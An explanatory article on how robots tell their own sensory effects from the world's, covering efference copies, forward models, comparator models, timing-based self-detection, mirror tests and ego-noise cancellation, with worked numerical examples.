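# How Robots Tell Their Own Effects from the World's: Sense of Agency, Self-Other Distinction and Mirror Tests

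## What it means for a robot to tell its own effects from the world's

When the image from a robot's camera slides to the left, either the robot's head has turned to the right or the scene has moved, and the image alone may not show which. Telling the two apart is a simple case of self-other distinction, which means sorting sensed events or bodies into one's own and everything else. Some researchers have built robots that do this by predicting how each movement will change their sensor readings, and a few have put such robots in front of a mirror to see whether they treat the reflection as themselves. Most of the ideas come from physiology and psychology, because any animal that moves has the same problem.

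### Reafference and the efference copy

When a person's eyes move, the image on the retina changes drastically, but the scene looks still. Physiologists call a sensory change reafference when one's own movement causes it and exafference when anything else does. A receptor responds to both in the same way, so the central nervous system has to separate them. It does so with internal copies of motor commands, as Fukutomi and Carlson explain in *A History of Corollary Discharge* (2020).

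Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt in Germany, and Roger Sperry in the United States, arrived at this idea independently in 1950. The prevailing view of the nervous system at the time started with a stimulus and followed it to a reflex. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt started with the motor command instead. In a passage that Hoffmann (2018) translates, they ask what happens to the sensory input that the command causes.

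Von Holst and Mittelstaedt wanted to explain why a fly's visual reflex doesn't interfere with its voluntary movement. A fly that sees its surroundings drift to the right turns right as well, which steadies its view. When the fly turns left of its own accord, its surroundings also drift to the right across its eyes, yet the reflex doesn't pull it back. To test whether voluntary movement switches the reflex off, they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction of the drift. The fly circled repeatedly as soon as it began to move, which suggests the reflex was still on, because otherwise the reversal should have made no difference. In darkness the fly moved more or less normally, according to *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, so the circling depended on what the fly saw.

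They explained the circling by subtraction. When the motor centre commands a left turn, it also sends a copy of the command, called the efference copy, which cancels the rightward drift that the turn should produce. If rightward drift counts as +1, a normal fly's eyes deliver +1, the copy subtracts 1, and the reflex has nothing to respond to. With the head upside down, the eyes deliver −1, the copy still subtracts 1, and the result is −2. The reflex responds to this as a strong leftward drift and turns the fly further left, which produces more leftward drift and keeps the fly circling.

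Sperry found similar circling in a fish after he had rotated one of its eyes and covered the other. He then removed parts of the brain in turn. The circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre, that received input from the rotated eye. He called the internal signal a "corollary discharge", and many writers use this term interchangeably with "efference copy". Fukutomi and Carlson define an efference copy more narrowly, as a signal for subtracting predictable input, and a corollary discharge as any motor-related signal that influences sensory processing, whether it suppresses or enhances the input.

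The difference matters because reafference can be useful as well as a nuisance. The African fish that Fukutomi and Carlson study produce electric pulses. A fish's own pulse is noise when it is detecting the pulses of other fish, but it is the signal when the fish senses nearby objects by how they distort that pulse. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* argues more generally that the focus on efference copies tends to present reafference as a disturbance to remove, although self-induced change is also central to perception. A robot that turns its head to get a better look is likewise using reafference to perceive.

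### Forward models and prediction error

A motor command and a camera image come in different units. Nobody can subtract "turn the neck ten degrees" from a grid of pixels, so something has to convert the command into an expected sensation first. That is the job of a forward model. Miall and Wolpert, in *Forward models for physiological motor control*, describe it as a representation of the motor system that predicts the next state from the current state and the motor command. For a robot that has to check its sensors, the useful output is the sensation that goes with that state. Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026), in *Building a robotic self*, write the prediction as

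ô = m(z, a) + r

where ô is the predicted observation, z the robot's internal estimate of its own state, a the action it commands and r noise. The function m, which the robot learns, covers two steps: how the state changes under a command, and what the sensors should register in the resulting state. The efference copy enters as a. The state has to be there too, because the same command has different effects in different positions. A neck that has already reached its stop will not turn, whatever the motor receives.

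The prediction error is the difference between the actual observation o and the predicted one:

e = o − ô

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan list cancelling the sensory effects of one's own movements as one of four problems in motor control that a forward model could help solve. Another is delay. Sensory feedback arrives too late to steer a fast movement, and a prediction can stand in for it until it comes. So a robot may well have a forward model for control before it needs one to tell self from other.

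### The comparator model

*Cortical candidates for self-other distinction based on visual and action cues* (Limanowski, 2026) describes the comparator model for a person watching their own movement. The motor system issues a command and sends a copy to the forward model, which predicts what the movement will look like. The body moves, and after a delay the eyes supply the actual view. The comparator holds the prediction until then, so that both refer to the same moment, and compares the two. A match suggests that the movement was the person's own, and the brain can turn down the sensation. A mismatch means that at least part of what the person sees was unpredicted and probably came from outside.

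The table applies this to the robot's camera, using invented numbers. In this example, each degree the head turns right shifts the image 10 pixels left, and there is no noise.

| What happens | Predicted shift | Actual shift | Prediction error | Joint sensor in the neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot turns its head 10° and the scene is still | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10° |
| The head is still and the scene moves | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0° |
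| The robot turns its head 10° and the scene also moves | 100 | 130 | 30 | 10° |
| A person turns the robot's head 10° by hand | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10° |

In the third row, the error reveals an outside contribution and also gives its size, 30 pixels, with the robot's own share already subtracted.

The model also serves as a theory of human experience, in which an event feels like one's own doing when predicted and actual sensation match. The psychologist Chris Frith used a model of this kind to explain why some people with schizophrenia report that other people or things control their bodies. On this account, if the prediction fails, the patient's own movement feels as though it was caused from outside. Researchers dispute how much of the sense of agency the comparison can explain. Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea (2021) argue in *The Forward Model* that it cannot by itself account for the explicit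 judgement "I did that".

Supporters of the model also disagree about which comparison produces the sense of agency. In *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), the philosopher Shaun Gallagher attributes it to an early comparison between the intention and the efference copy, before any feedback arrives. On this version, a robot could have the signal for agency before its arm moves. The later comparison with actual feedback produces the sense that the moving body is one's own. Limanowski ties agency to the later comparison, as do Welniarz and colleagues and, in their account of robots, Butz and colleagues, although all of them, like Gallagher, speak of a comparator.

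### What engineers want from the distinction

The simplest use of this distinction is to stop a robot from reacting to itself. *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* (Hafner, Loviken and colleagues, 2020) reviews several early examples. In one, from 2018, a small humanoid robot moved its arm in front of an object. A neural network used the arm's position and the motor command to predict which pixels the arm would cover, and the system used that prediction to fade the arm out of the camera image.

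The signal left after the subtraction can also be informative. In the same review, another robot, with two wheels, learned to predict its own motor noise by driving at random around a flat arena. The experimenters then put a ramp in the middle. The prediction error rose whenever the robot was on the ramp, so the robot could detect the slope from sound alone.

Contact should work in much the same way, though there is less evidence for it. Hafner and colleagues mention a preliminary study in which a model learned to predict the sensory consequences of touch, and they note that self-touch is usually more predictable than touch from someone else. A force on the arm that the commanded movement does not account for is therefore reason to suspect that the arm has hit something or someone. This is part of the appeal for robots that work near people. Butz and colleagues argue that in such settings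 a robust self-representation matters for safety, interpretability and accountability.

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) describe how animals filter out the predictable effects of their own actions so that outside events stand out. They suggest that the same circuits contribute to the sense of agency. They list this filtering among several biological principles that are not central to the development of AI for robots, which relies largely on data that people have selected in advance.

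### Agency, ownership and the mirror

Agency concerns whether I caused a movement, while body ownership concerns whether the body that moved is mine. In ordinary voluntary movement the answer to both is yes, so only unusual cases separate them. Gallagher gives the example of a person pushed from behind, who has no doubt that she is moving but no sense of having caused the movement.

The last row of the table is the robot's equivalent. The joint sensor registers a turn of 10 degrees and the image shifts by the matching amount, which is consistent with the head being the robot's own. Only the missing command shows that the robot did not turn it. Limanowski argues that, in human vision, comparing a limb's seen position with its felt position can show whether the limb is one's own, but not what caused it to move. A robot could therefore solve the opening problem of whether its head or the scene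 moved from its joint sensors alone, and still be unable to tell whether it caused the movement.

Physiologists also have to distinguish the effects of an efference copy, a copy of the motor command, from those of sensory feedback. In crayfish, certain visual neurons stop responding while the eye moves, which suggests an efference copy. But they also stop when an experimenter moves the eye, even though there is then no command to copy. Sensory feedback must cause the effect in that case, and it could also explain the effect when the animal moves its own eye. In restrained crickets, a neuron that responds to air currents was inhibited whenever the leg nerve fired as if for walking. The crickets did not move, so the inhibition had to come from the command. Fukutomi and Carlson describe both experiments. Researchers can test robots in the same ways, by moving the body without a command or by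 sending the command and blocking the movement.

Ownership can also shift without any movement. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible fake hand and the participant's hidden real hand in synchrony, and many participants come to feel that the fake hand is theirs. They also judge their real hand to be closer to the fake one than it is. In 2018, a robot arm with vision, touch and joint sensing showed a similar drift in its estimate of its hand's position. Butz and colleagues present this as a working model of how ownership adapts. An observer can measure the drift without settling whether the robot feels anything.

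The reverse case, agency without ownership, occurs when someone uses a computer mouse. Butz and colleagues cite experiments in which people steer a dot on a screen with a stylus. People sense that they are moving the dot, even though it isn't part of their bodies, and this sense is weaker when the experimenter inverts the dot's direction.

In front of a mirror, a robot also has to work out whether the figure it sees is itself. The figure moves when the robot moves, but so would a dot under the robot's control. To recognize the figure as itself, the robot has to connect something it sees at a distance with the body it is moving. Butz and colleagues name two kinds of cue for this, movement and appearance, and the two usual tests use them differently. In a movement-matching test, the robot has to decide whether a figure is its own reflection by comparing the motion it sees with the motion it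 predicts from its commands. In a mark test, the robot has to respond to a mark on its own body that it can see only in the mirror, typically by reaching for it.

### Two readings of the minimal self

Researchers often describe agency and ownership as the two components of a minimal self. Gallagher introduced the term to cognitive science readers in 2000, defining it as a consciousness of oneself as an immediate subject of experience, unextended in time. This self remains without memory or a life story. He contrasted it with the narrative self, which has a past and a future and which people tell stories about.

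Gallagher also discussed a robot that Jun Tani built in the 1990s, which combined predictions about its surroundings with input from its sensors. While the two agreed, the robot ran smoothly. When they conflicted, it had to take its own current state into account, and Tani located its "self" in those moments of breakdown. This is nearly the reverse of the comparator model, in which a match marks an event as one's own. Gallagher commented that a minimal self in a machine would mean dropping the part of the philosophical proposal he was discussing that defines the self as a conscious subject.

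Later writers have disagreed about that condition. On the functional reading, a minimal self is a set of capacities. Butz and colleagues set experience aside and look for mechanisms that can answer two questions, "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" On the experiential reading, the minimal self is the first-person character of experience. Gallagher (2023), in *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument*, relates it to phenomenal experience and sentience, and describes it as a form of self-awareness that exists before any reflection. A robot that never confused its own movements with other people's would have much of what the functional reading requires, but it might still lack a minimal self in the experiential sense. Philosophers dispute which of the two should be called the minimal self.

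Both readings can appear in a single paper. Hafner and colleagues (2020) define the minimal self as the "pre-reflective experience of being a self". As a first simplification, they suggest that the lower a robot's error in predicting the consequences of its own actions, the stronger its sense of agency and body ownership. This measures how well the robot predicts, and they add that the field is far from establishing whether artificial agents can have subjective experiences at all.

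## Detecting the self by timing and correlation

A robot can find its own hand in a camera image by detecting what moves when it sends a command to its motors. It doesn't need to predict where the hand will go. Psychologists use the term contingency for a dependable relation between an action and what is sensed afterward. The developmental psychologist John S. Watson proposed that infants use contingency to find their own bodies. On his account, three-month-olds treat an event as their own doing only if it follows a motor command after a particular short delay.

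Movement alone may carry enough information to detect the self. *Self-detection in robots* (Stoytchev, 2011) describes an experiment in which Flom and Bahrick put socks with luminous dots on five-month-olds and showed them only the dots on a television screen. The infants could tell a live view of their own legs from a recording of another infant's.

### Two ways to find a body

Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, divide early work on self-detection in robots into two opposite strategies. The first treats the body as whatever is always there, which Yoshikawa and colleagues used to build a model of what a robot's body looks like. The second treats the body as what moves and what the robot can control. Fitzpatrick and Metta looked for movement in the image that correlated with the motor signal. Natale and colleagues made this more robust by having the robot wave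 its hand rhythmically and keeping only the pixels that moved with the same period as the wrist.

The first strategy works while the robot is still, but the robot could mistake a smudge on the lens for part of its body. The strategy is little help with a mirror, because a reflection is in view only while the robot faces the glass. A hand and its reflection move together, so most work on robots and mirrors starts from movement.

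### Learning how long an effect takes

Stoytchev turned Watson's proposal into a program for a robot arm with six coloured markers on it. A camera on a tripod watched the arm make 500 random movements over 45 minutes. The program reduced the video to a yes-or-no signal for each marker, counting a marker as moving if it had shifted by more than 1.5 pixels in the last tenth of a second.

The robot first had to learn the delay between its commands and the movements it saw. Whenever a marker started to move, the program measured the time since the last command and added it to a histogram. The arm's own movements clustered around one delay, while unrelated movements spread across the whole range. The program then discarded every bin less than half as high as the peak and averaged the rest. In two runs with the arm alone, the estimates were 1.03 and 1.04 seconds. The estimate hardly changed when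 a second arm moved independently, or when the wall held six markers that sometimes seemed to move as the arm passed in front of them. The delay was long because the arm's controller was slow.

Stoytchev had only one arm, so he made the second by pasting footage from another run into the video. He also made an imitator by pasting in the first arm's own footage 20 frames late, a lag of about two-thirds of a second. This time the histogram had two peaks, near 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and the program's estimate was 1.36, which was wrong for both arms. Choosing the earlier peak would have solved the problem. Stoytchev left the program as it was, partly because animals trained on several delays also learn the average, and partly because nobody copies another body's random movements continuously for 45 minutes. The second reason is reasonable, but it means the robot should learn its delay before it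 is exposed to a good imitator.

### Counting the matches

Once the robot knows its delay, it can check whether each marker moves on time. Stoytchev allowed a margin of 25% either side, a figure in line with studies of how animals judge time. With the delay set to 1.035 seconds, a movement counted as a match if it began between 0.776 and 1.294 seconds after a command. The program then calculated two fractions for each marker:

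necessity index = matching movements / motor commands

sufficiency index = matching movements / all movements of that marker

The robot labelled a marker "self" if both indices were above 0.75. Each index rules out a different kind of coincidence. Something that keeps stopping and starting may well move after every command, but most of its movements fall outside the window, so its sufficiency index is low. Something that moves only once, and happens to do so within the window, has a perfect sufficiency index but a necessity index close to zero.

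At first the robot failed to recognize its own shoulder. Three joints can move in seven combinations, but the shoulder markers move in only four, which keeps their necessity index below 0.6. Stoytchev therefore calculated this index separately for each combination and required a high value for at least one. With that change, the robot sorted every marker correctly in the three tests below. In each pair of figures, the first is the highest necessity index for any combination, and the second is the sufficiency index.

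| What else was in view | Lowest values for the robot's own markers | Highest values for the other markers |
|---|---|---|
| A second arm moving independently | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.23, 0.12 |
| Six markers on the wall | 0.98, 0.84 | 0.19, 0.18 |
| A second arm copying the first 0.66 seconds late | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.06, 0.01 |

The independent arm's sufficiency indices, between 0.10 and 0.12, are about what chance would produce. The window is roughly half a second wide and a command comes every five seconds, so about one unrelated movement in ten should fall inside it. If commands came every two seconds, about one in four would. A wider window allows for more variation in the robot's own delay, but more unrelated movements will fall inside it by chance.

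The imitator was the easiest case, provided that the robot already had the correct delay, because nearly all the copied movements began too late. An imitator that started moving within about 0.26 seconds of the arm would fall inside the window, and the robot would label it "self".

Stoytchev also placed a television in the robot's view that showed its arm live from a second camera. At first, the program failed to identify three of the six markers on the screen as the robot's own, because the arm kept moving out of the picture. He then had the program ignore any command after which a marker was visible for less than 80% of the relevant frames, and it identified five of the six. The sixth was yellow and looked much like the wall behind it on the screen. Stoytchev calls this self-detection and distinguishes it from self-recognition, which he thinks requires a much more detailed representation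 of the body.

He also argues that necessity and sufficiency together reveal cause and effect, whereas earlier robots had relied on probabilities. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, since both indices are estimates of conditional probabilities, as he acknowledges in a footnote. A better reason to read the results causally is that the robot chose its commands at random. If something consistently moves at the expected delay after random commands, the commands are probably causing it to move. But they also cause an imitator to move, because it copies the movements it sees, so even a proven causal link doesn't show that the moving thing is part of the robot.

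### Weighing rival explanations

Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, compared explanations instead of counting matches. Their robot, Nico, was an upper-body humanoid with the proportions of a one-year-old. For each moving region in the camera image, its program kept track of three possibilities:

- The region is inanimate and appears to move only now and then, at random.
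- It is Nico, and whether it moves depends on whether Nico's motors are running.
- It is another animate being, and whether it moves depends on motors that Nico can't observe.

The "self" explanation needs two probabilities, P(m|φ) for seeing movement while the motors run and P(m|¬φ) for seeing it while they don't. In each frame, the program takes the probability of what it saw, given the state of the motors, and multiplies it into a running total:

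L(self) = P(M₁|Φ₁) × P(M₂|Φ₂) × … × P(Mₜ|Φₜ)

Here M records whether the region moved and Φ whether the motors ran. The "other" explanation uses the same two probabilities, but the program must infer from the movement when the other being's "motors" were on. The only further assumption is that a moving body tends to keep moving and a still body tends to stay still. The program weights the three totals by the assumed frequency of each kind of thing (0.8 for inanimate, 0.1 for each of the others) and rescales them to add up to 1.

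Nico learned the probabilities by watching its own arm for four minutes, with no mirror and no labels. The arm made a one-second sweep about every five seconds, while students sometimes walked past in the hall. Every probability started at 0.5. The program updated the "self" values from every region it saw, weighting each region by its current probability of being Nico. After four minutes, P(m|φ) had risen to about 0.73 and P(m|¬φ) had fallen to 0.11, while the chance of random movement had fallen to 0.02. A single frame of movement with the motors running was therefore about 36 times as probable for Nico's arm as for an inanimate object, which is enough to overturn the initial 8-to-1 preference for "inanimate".

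Gold and Scassellati then froze the values and put Nico in front of a mirror. It classified the reflection as "self" after one complete arm movement. Next, Gold sat in front of the robot for two minutes, doing things that ranged from checking his watch to juggling, and Nico classified him as "animate other". They repeated the whole procedure, including the learning, 20 times, and the robot classified both correctly every time. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati called the method "this dumb simple algorithm".

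Gold and Scassellati concluded that a robot can recognize its reflection in this sense without any social understanding. They added that Nico had not taken the full mirror test, since it had only grouped its real arm with the reflected one. Researchers later had Nico use a mirror to locate objects.

### A worked example, and the perfect imitator

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a robot sees its own hand moving in 90% of frames when its motor runs and in 10% when it does not. Another body moves in 50% of frames either way. Each frame then multiplies the odds of "self" against "other" by one of two factors:

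| Motor | Movement seen | Probability if self | Probability if other | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| On | No | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Off | Yes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Off | No | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

If the odds start even and the robot sees movement in ten frames, all with the motor on, the odds in favour of "self" become 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. One more motor-on frame without movement multiplies them by 0.2, to about 71 to 1, so a miss cancels nearly three matches. The figure of 357 is too high if all ten frames come from a single sweep, because something that happened to start moving with the arm will probably still be moving a tenth of a second later.

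If a perfect imitator replaced the hand and moved in exactly the same frames, every factor would be the same. The imitator would also score 357 to 1, and watching for longer would only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer. None of the program's explanations describes an imitator, because the program assumes that another body's movements are unrelated to the robot's motor. Adding a fourth explanation, "someone is copying me", wouldn't help. It would predict movement in 90% and 10% of frames, just as "self" does, so no frame would change the odds between the two. Only the robot's initial estimate of how common imitators are could separate them.

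Real imitators lag behind the robot, but the robot may still classify them as "self". Suppose the motor runs for 10 frames out of every 50 and the imitator lags by five frames. It misses the first five frames of each movement and keeps moving for five frames after the hand has stopped, which gives 10 mismatches and 40 matches. The odds still favour "self" by about 1,660 to 1. Most of the apparent evidence comes from things staying still when the robot does, so a lamp that never moves gets the same score, with 10 mismatches while the motor is on and 40 matches while it is off.

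This is why the choice of rival explanations matters. Nico's program had an "inanimate" explanation that would fit the lamp far better than "self". Its "other" explanation allowed for long rests, so a person sitting still while the arm was still would not look much like Nico. According to Stoytchev, a 2009 article by Gold and Scassellati reports that a version of the method was not confused when a person tried to mimic the robot. That is good evidence that the method can distinguish the robot from human mimics, who are late and inexact, but a perfect imitator would still pass as "self". Researchers later tested a method based on active inference against imitators, using a robot called TIAGo.

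### Using speed and direction

Yes-or-no signals discard a lot of information, so a hand that goes up when the robot's hand goes down scores as well as one that follows it exactly. This can be useful with a television or a mirror, where the image may be smaller than the real arm or face the other way. Gold and Scassellati chose these simpler signals, but they point out that their equations would also work with joint angles and whole trajectories, which would make the robot harder to fool.

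Demirel, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2021), in *Distinguishing Self, Other, and Autonomy From Visual Feedback*, used correlations between velocities. In their simulation, two arms faced each other across a ball that could slide along a line. Each arm had three joints and three tracked points, and the ball had one tracked point. Over 50,000 random interactions, the velocities of points on the same arm correlated, and more strongly the closer together the points were. These correlations sort the points into two bodies, but the patterns for the two arms were nearly identical, so the robot can't tell from vision alone which body is its own. It also needs its motor signals. The joint at the base of each arm correlated strongly with the movement of all three points on that arm.

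The ball is harder to classify. Its velocity correlated with an arm's motors while that arm was touching it, but with no motor over the data as a whole. Correlation is also symmetrical, so it can't show whether the arm pushed the ball or the ball pushed the arm. To find the direction, Demirel and colleagues devised a measure called acceleration transfer. At each moment it compares the accelerations of two points and registers a transfer if they have opposite signs and neither is close to zero. The size of the transfer is the difference between the two accelerations, capped at the smaller of them. When an arm hits the ball, the arm slows as the ball speeds up, and the measure registers a transfer from arm to ball. An object that only receives acceleration is passive, while one that also passes it on can probably move by itself.

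The researchers tested acceleration transfer in a simulation with seven perfectly tracked points. They ran 100 trials in each of seven scenarios, using simulated touch to establish which arm had really pushed the ball. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed pushes and false alarms. Acceleration transfer scored between 0.77 and 0.91, and did worst in the two scenarios where the arm that wasn't pushing the ball moved randomly back and forth. Transfer entropy, an established measure of directed influence that needs much more data and computation, scored between 0.48 and 0.91. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal helps to predict another, never exceeded 0.67.

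Sending commands at unpredictable times makes coincidental matches rare, whereas a hand that waves at a steady rhythm can match anything else with the same period. Demirel and colleagues had to randomize the two arms separately, because otherwise the arms' movements would have correlated for no physical reason. But they also had to sustain each movement for a while, because jerky movements produced many false transfers.

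### What timing leaves out

All of these methods depend on the robot's delay staying roughly constant. Stoytchev's robot learned its delay once and kept it. If a new controller made half of the arm's movements start two seconds after the command, both indices would fall to about 0.5 and the robot would no longer classify the arm as its own. Nico compared movement and motor activity in the same frame, and its confidence dipped periodically. Gold and Scassellati attributed these dips to the short time its motors needed to reach a visible speed.

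A body part that isn't moving is also hard to identify. The 2004 version of Nico's method could pick out the robot's body only while it was moving. The later version ignored anything that had not moved since the experiment began, so it could classify the robot's arm but never its torso. Stoytchev's robot kept its scores for each marker, so it could still identify its arm at rest, but only because the markers were easy to track. The method in *Yielding Self-Perception in Robots Through Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2017) does not need to track body parts.

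The more basic limitation is that these methods infer body ownership from agency. If a person pushed Stoytchev's robot arm 250 times during 500 commands, about a third of its movements would not follow a command. The sufficiency index would drop to around 0.7, and the robot would classify its own arm as "other". It would also classify a stick in its hand or a cursor under its control as "self". Stoytchev sees some of this as an advantage, because a robot could keep track of what belongs to its body after changing its gripper. It is less helpful when a robot has to tell its hand from its hand's reflection, since both move at the expected time after a command.

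### Before or after a forward model

Demirel and colleagues argue that self-other distinction should come before forward models in development. A newborn, or a new robot, receives far more signals than it can learn to predict. If it first finds out which signals go with its own motor commands, it has much less to learn. They compare this to playing an unfamiliar video game. By pressing buttons at random, the player discovers which figure is theirs long before they can predict what it will do. If someone then reverses the controls, the player's predictions are wrong, but they still know which figure they control.

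The researchers present this order as an assumption, and their simulation doesn't test it. Their best support is a practical result from an earlier study, in which a learning program improved faster when it had information about which features it controlled. The video game example is also not clear-cut. As in the stylus experiments that Butz and colleagues cite, a player with reversed controls may feel less in control of a figure while still knowing that it is theirs. Prediction could therefore matter for the feeling of control even if correlation is enough to identify which figure the player controls.

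The line between correlation and a forward model is also unclear. Nico's P(m|φ) predicts only whether something will move, given what the robot's motors are doing, but Gold and Scassellati call it a forward model. Demirel and colleagues concede that their own method could count as a forward model of purely visual features. So the disagreement is partly about how much a robot has to predict before it can detect itself. More recent work tends towards more prediction. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, in *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, describe an emerging view that layered networks of predictive models can generate key features of the self in robots.

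## Learning a forward model and reading its errors

A robot that checks only timing can't distinguish its own hand moving left on command from another hand moving right at the same moment. A forward model predicts what the robot should see or hear after each command, so the robot can also check direction and distance. The robot has to learn these predictions from its own movements, and an engineer then has to choose how large the error can be before the robot treats a movement as not its own.

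### From random movements to a decision

Robots often learn a forward model through motor babbling, which means making random movements and recording what follows. In 2005, Dearden and Demiris, in *Learning Forward Models for Robots*, combined babbling with a camera tracker that needed no prior information. Their robot then used the model to imitate human movements. To use such a model for self-other distinction, an engineer would take these steps in order:

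1. Have the robot make exploratory movements that cover the positions and speeds it will use later.
2. Record each command, the position of the joints and the sensation that follows.
3. Train a predictor to work out the sensation from the position and the command.
4. Measure the predictor's errors on fresh movements while nothing else is moving nearby.
5. Choose a threshold that most of those errors stay below.
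6. Classify a new event as self-caused if its error is below the threshold and as foreign if it is above.

Lang, Schillaci and Hafner carried out the first four steps with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency* (2018). They sent 500 random commands to four joints of its left arm in front of a plain blue screen, while the camera in its forehead took 30 frames a second. This produced 23,945 training examples. A neural network learned to predict the whole greyscale camera image from the four joint angles and the latest change in each. The error for a frame was the average difference in brightness between the predicted and actual pixels.

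The researchers then tested 20 new random movements, both with only the robot's arm moving in front of the camera and with something else moving too, such as a human hand. The average error was higher with the extra movement in all 20 trials, and significantly so in 18. In the other two, the arm was so close to the camera that it hid the extra movement in more than half the frames. Those differences were also significant when the researchers counted only the frames in which the extra movement was visible.

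However, the network's "command" was the measured change in the joint angles. If someone had bent the arm by hand, the joint readings would have been the same as if the robot had moved it, and the error would have stayed low. So the experiment tests whether something besides the arm is moving, but can't show whether the robot or a person is moving the arm.

### Where to put the threshold

Lang and colleagues compared average errors but didn't classify events. A robot could do that by treating a movement as its own when the prediction error is below a threshold. Suppose its errors average 2 pixels for its own movements, with a standard deviation of 1, and 6 pixels for foreign movements, with a standard deviation of 2, and that both follow a bell curve. With a threshold of 4 pixels, the robot wrongly rejects 2.3% of its own movements, because the threshold is two standard deviations above their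 average error. It wrongly accepts 15.9% of foreign movements, because the threshold is only one standard deviation below their average.

Averaging several frames narrows both curves, and with four independent frames their standard deviations halve. The engineer can also lower the threshold to balance the two kinds of mistake.

| Method | Own movements rejected | Foreign movements accepted |
|---|---|---|
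| One frame, threshold 4 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Average of four frames, threshold 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Average of four frames, threshold 3.33 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

But successive video frames are far from independent. If the errors in any two of the four frames have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the 15.9% only to 14.9%. Lang and colleagues' significance tests have the same problem, because they treat every frame in a trial as a separate observation. The error rose in all 20 trials, which is stronger evidence than the very small p-values reported for some of those trials.

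The best threshold also depends on how common foreign events are. If they make up 1% of 10,000 events, a threshold of 4 on single frames catches 84 of the 100 foreign events but also flags about 226 of the robot's own, so nearly three in four alarms are false. An engineer also can't use the robot's own babbling to calculate what share of foreign movements will go undetected, since that depends on what those movements are.

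People make both kinds of mistake. The patients in Frith's account attribute their own movements to an outside source, and Pezzulo and colleagues also mention people attributing outside events to themselves.

The Nao's own movements were only narrowly separable from foreign ones. A threshold of 20.8 brightness units would have sorted 39 of the 40 average errors correctly, but the nearest averages on either side were 20.75 and 20.85, and nobody could have chosen that threshold without first seeing the results. The exception was one of the two movements of the robot's own that brought its arm close to the camera. Its average error was 27.1, higher than the foreign average in nine other trials. Hafner and colleagues suggest varying the tolerance with the context and the robot's state, which would help here. But a looser tolerance for positions that the robot predicts badly would also make it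 mistake more foreign movement for its own in those positions.

### Cancelling what the robot causes

A robot can also use its predictions to remove its own effects from its sensor readings. If a force sensor in the wrist registers 12 newtons during a movement that should produce 10, subtracting the prediction leaves the 2 newtons that came from outside. Damping instead reduces the whole signal when the robot expected most of it. Halving the 12 newtons leaves 6, of which only 1 is from outside. Damping keeps a predictable sensation from dominating, but it also weakens the outside part.

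People seem to feel a touch less strongly when they cause it themselves. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants moved one robot arm with their left hand while a second robot touched their right hand. The touch tickled more when the experimenters delayed it or altered its path, so the reduction depends on the touch matching the movement in both time and space. The paper also reviews a study in which newborns turned towards a touch on the cheek almost three times as often when it came from someone else as when it came from their own hand.

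In work by Lang and colleagues, the Nao also removed its own arm from its camera image by replacing the arm's predicted pixels with background. A ball-detection program found the ball in 28% of the original frames and 80% of the edited ones. The background came from an earlier photograph that already showed the ball, so this result mainly tests whether the network predicted the arm's position correctly. A second version filled each covered spot with what the camera had recently recorded there, and the program found the ball in 76% of frames. This is better evidence because the robot could do it without help, though only if the ball stays still while the arm hides it.

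A robot's motors make noise that interferes with its microphones, and roboticists call this self-generated noise ego-noise. In 2016, Schillaci, Hafner and two colleagues trained a robot to predict its own ego-noise. Georgie and colleagues report that the predictions damped the noise more when the robot itself was making the movement. Hafner and colleagues describe a related experiment with the two-wheeled robot that detected a ramp by sound. The robot learned a separate noise model for each of several movement patterns, then identified the pattern in a new sequence by choosing the model with the lowest error. This method needs no threshold, but the robot can recognize only the patterns it has learned. In the PACO-PLUS project, researchers used an efference copy to remove self-generated noise from the sensors of RunBot, a walking robot. RunBot could also detect a slope from the deviation that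 remained.

A robot can also cope with ego-noise without predicting it. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes a simulated robot whose light sensor also responded to its own motors. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful designs, found controllers that could cope with this interference. They moved in ways that avoided or shaped it, and some made use of it, rather than predicting and subtracting it. The system was very simple, but it shows that success despite self-caused noise is not, alone, evidence of a forward model.

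### Combining several cues

A movement can have the right shape and the wrong timing, or the other way round. Kahl and Kopp (2018), in *A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction*, simulated a system that combines the two with a third cue, the intention to act. It learned to write digits from recordings of one person's handwriting, and stored each way of writing a digit as a sequence of strokes with their timing. As it writes, it compares the strokes it sees with those it predicted:

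match = similarity of shape × exp(−(t − t̂)² / 2w²)

Here t is the actual delay, t̂ the predicted delay and w the tolerance for differences between them. A stroke that is late by w keeps 61% of its score and one that is late by 2w keeps 14%, however good its shape. The intention determines which sequence counts. The system then updates its estimate of agency:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (match − old estimate)

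K = F / (F + π)

F is the free energy, which in this model reflects how badly the predictions fit, and π is the precision of the predictions. With invented values of 0.5 for the old estimate, 0.9 for the match and 0.25 for K, the new estimate is 0.6. Because the update is gradual, one bad stroke does not determine the estimate.

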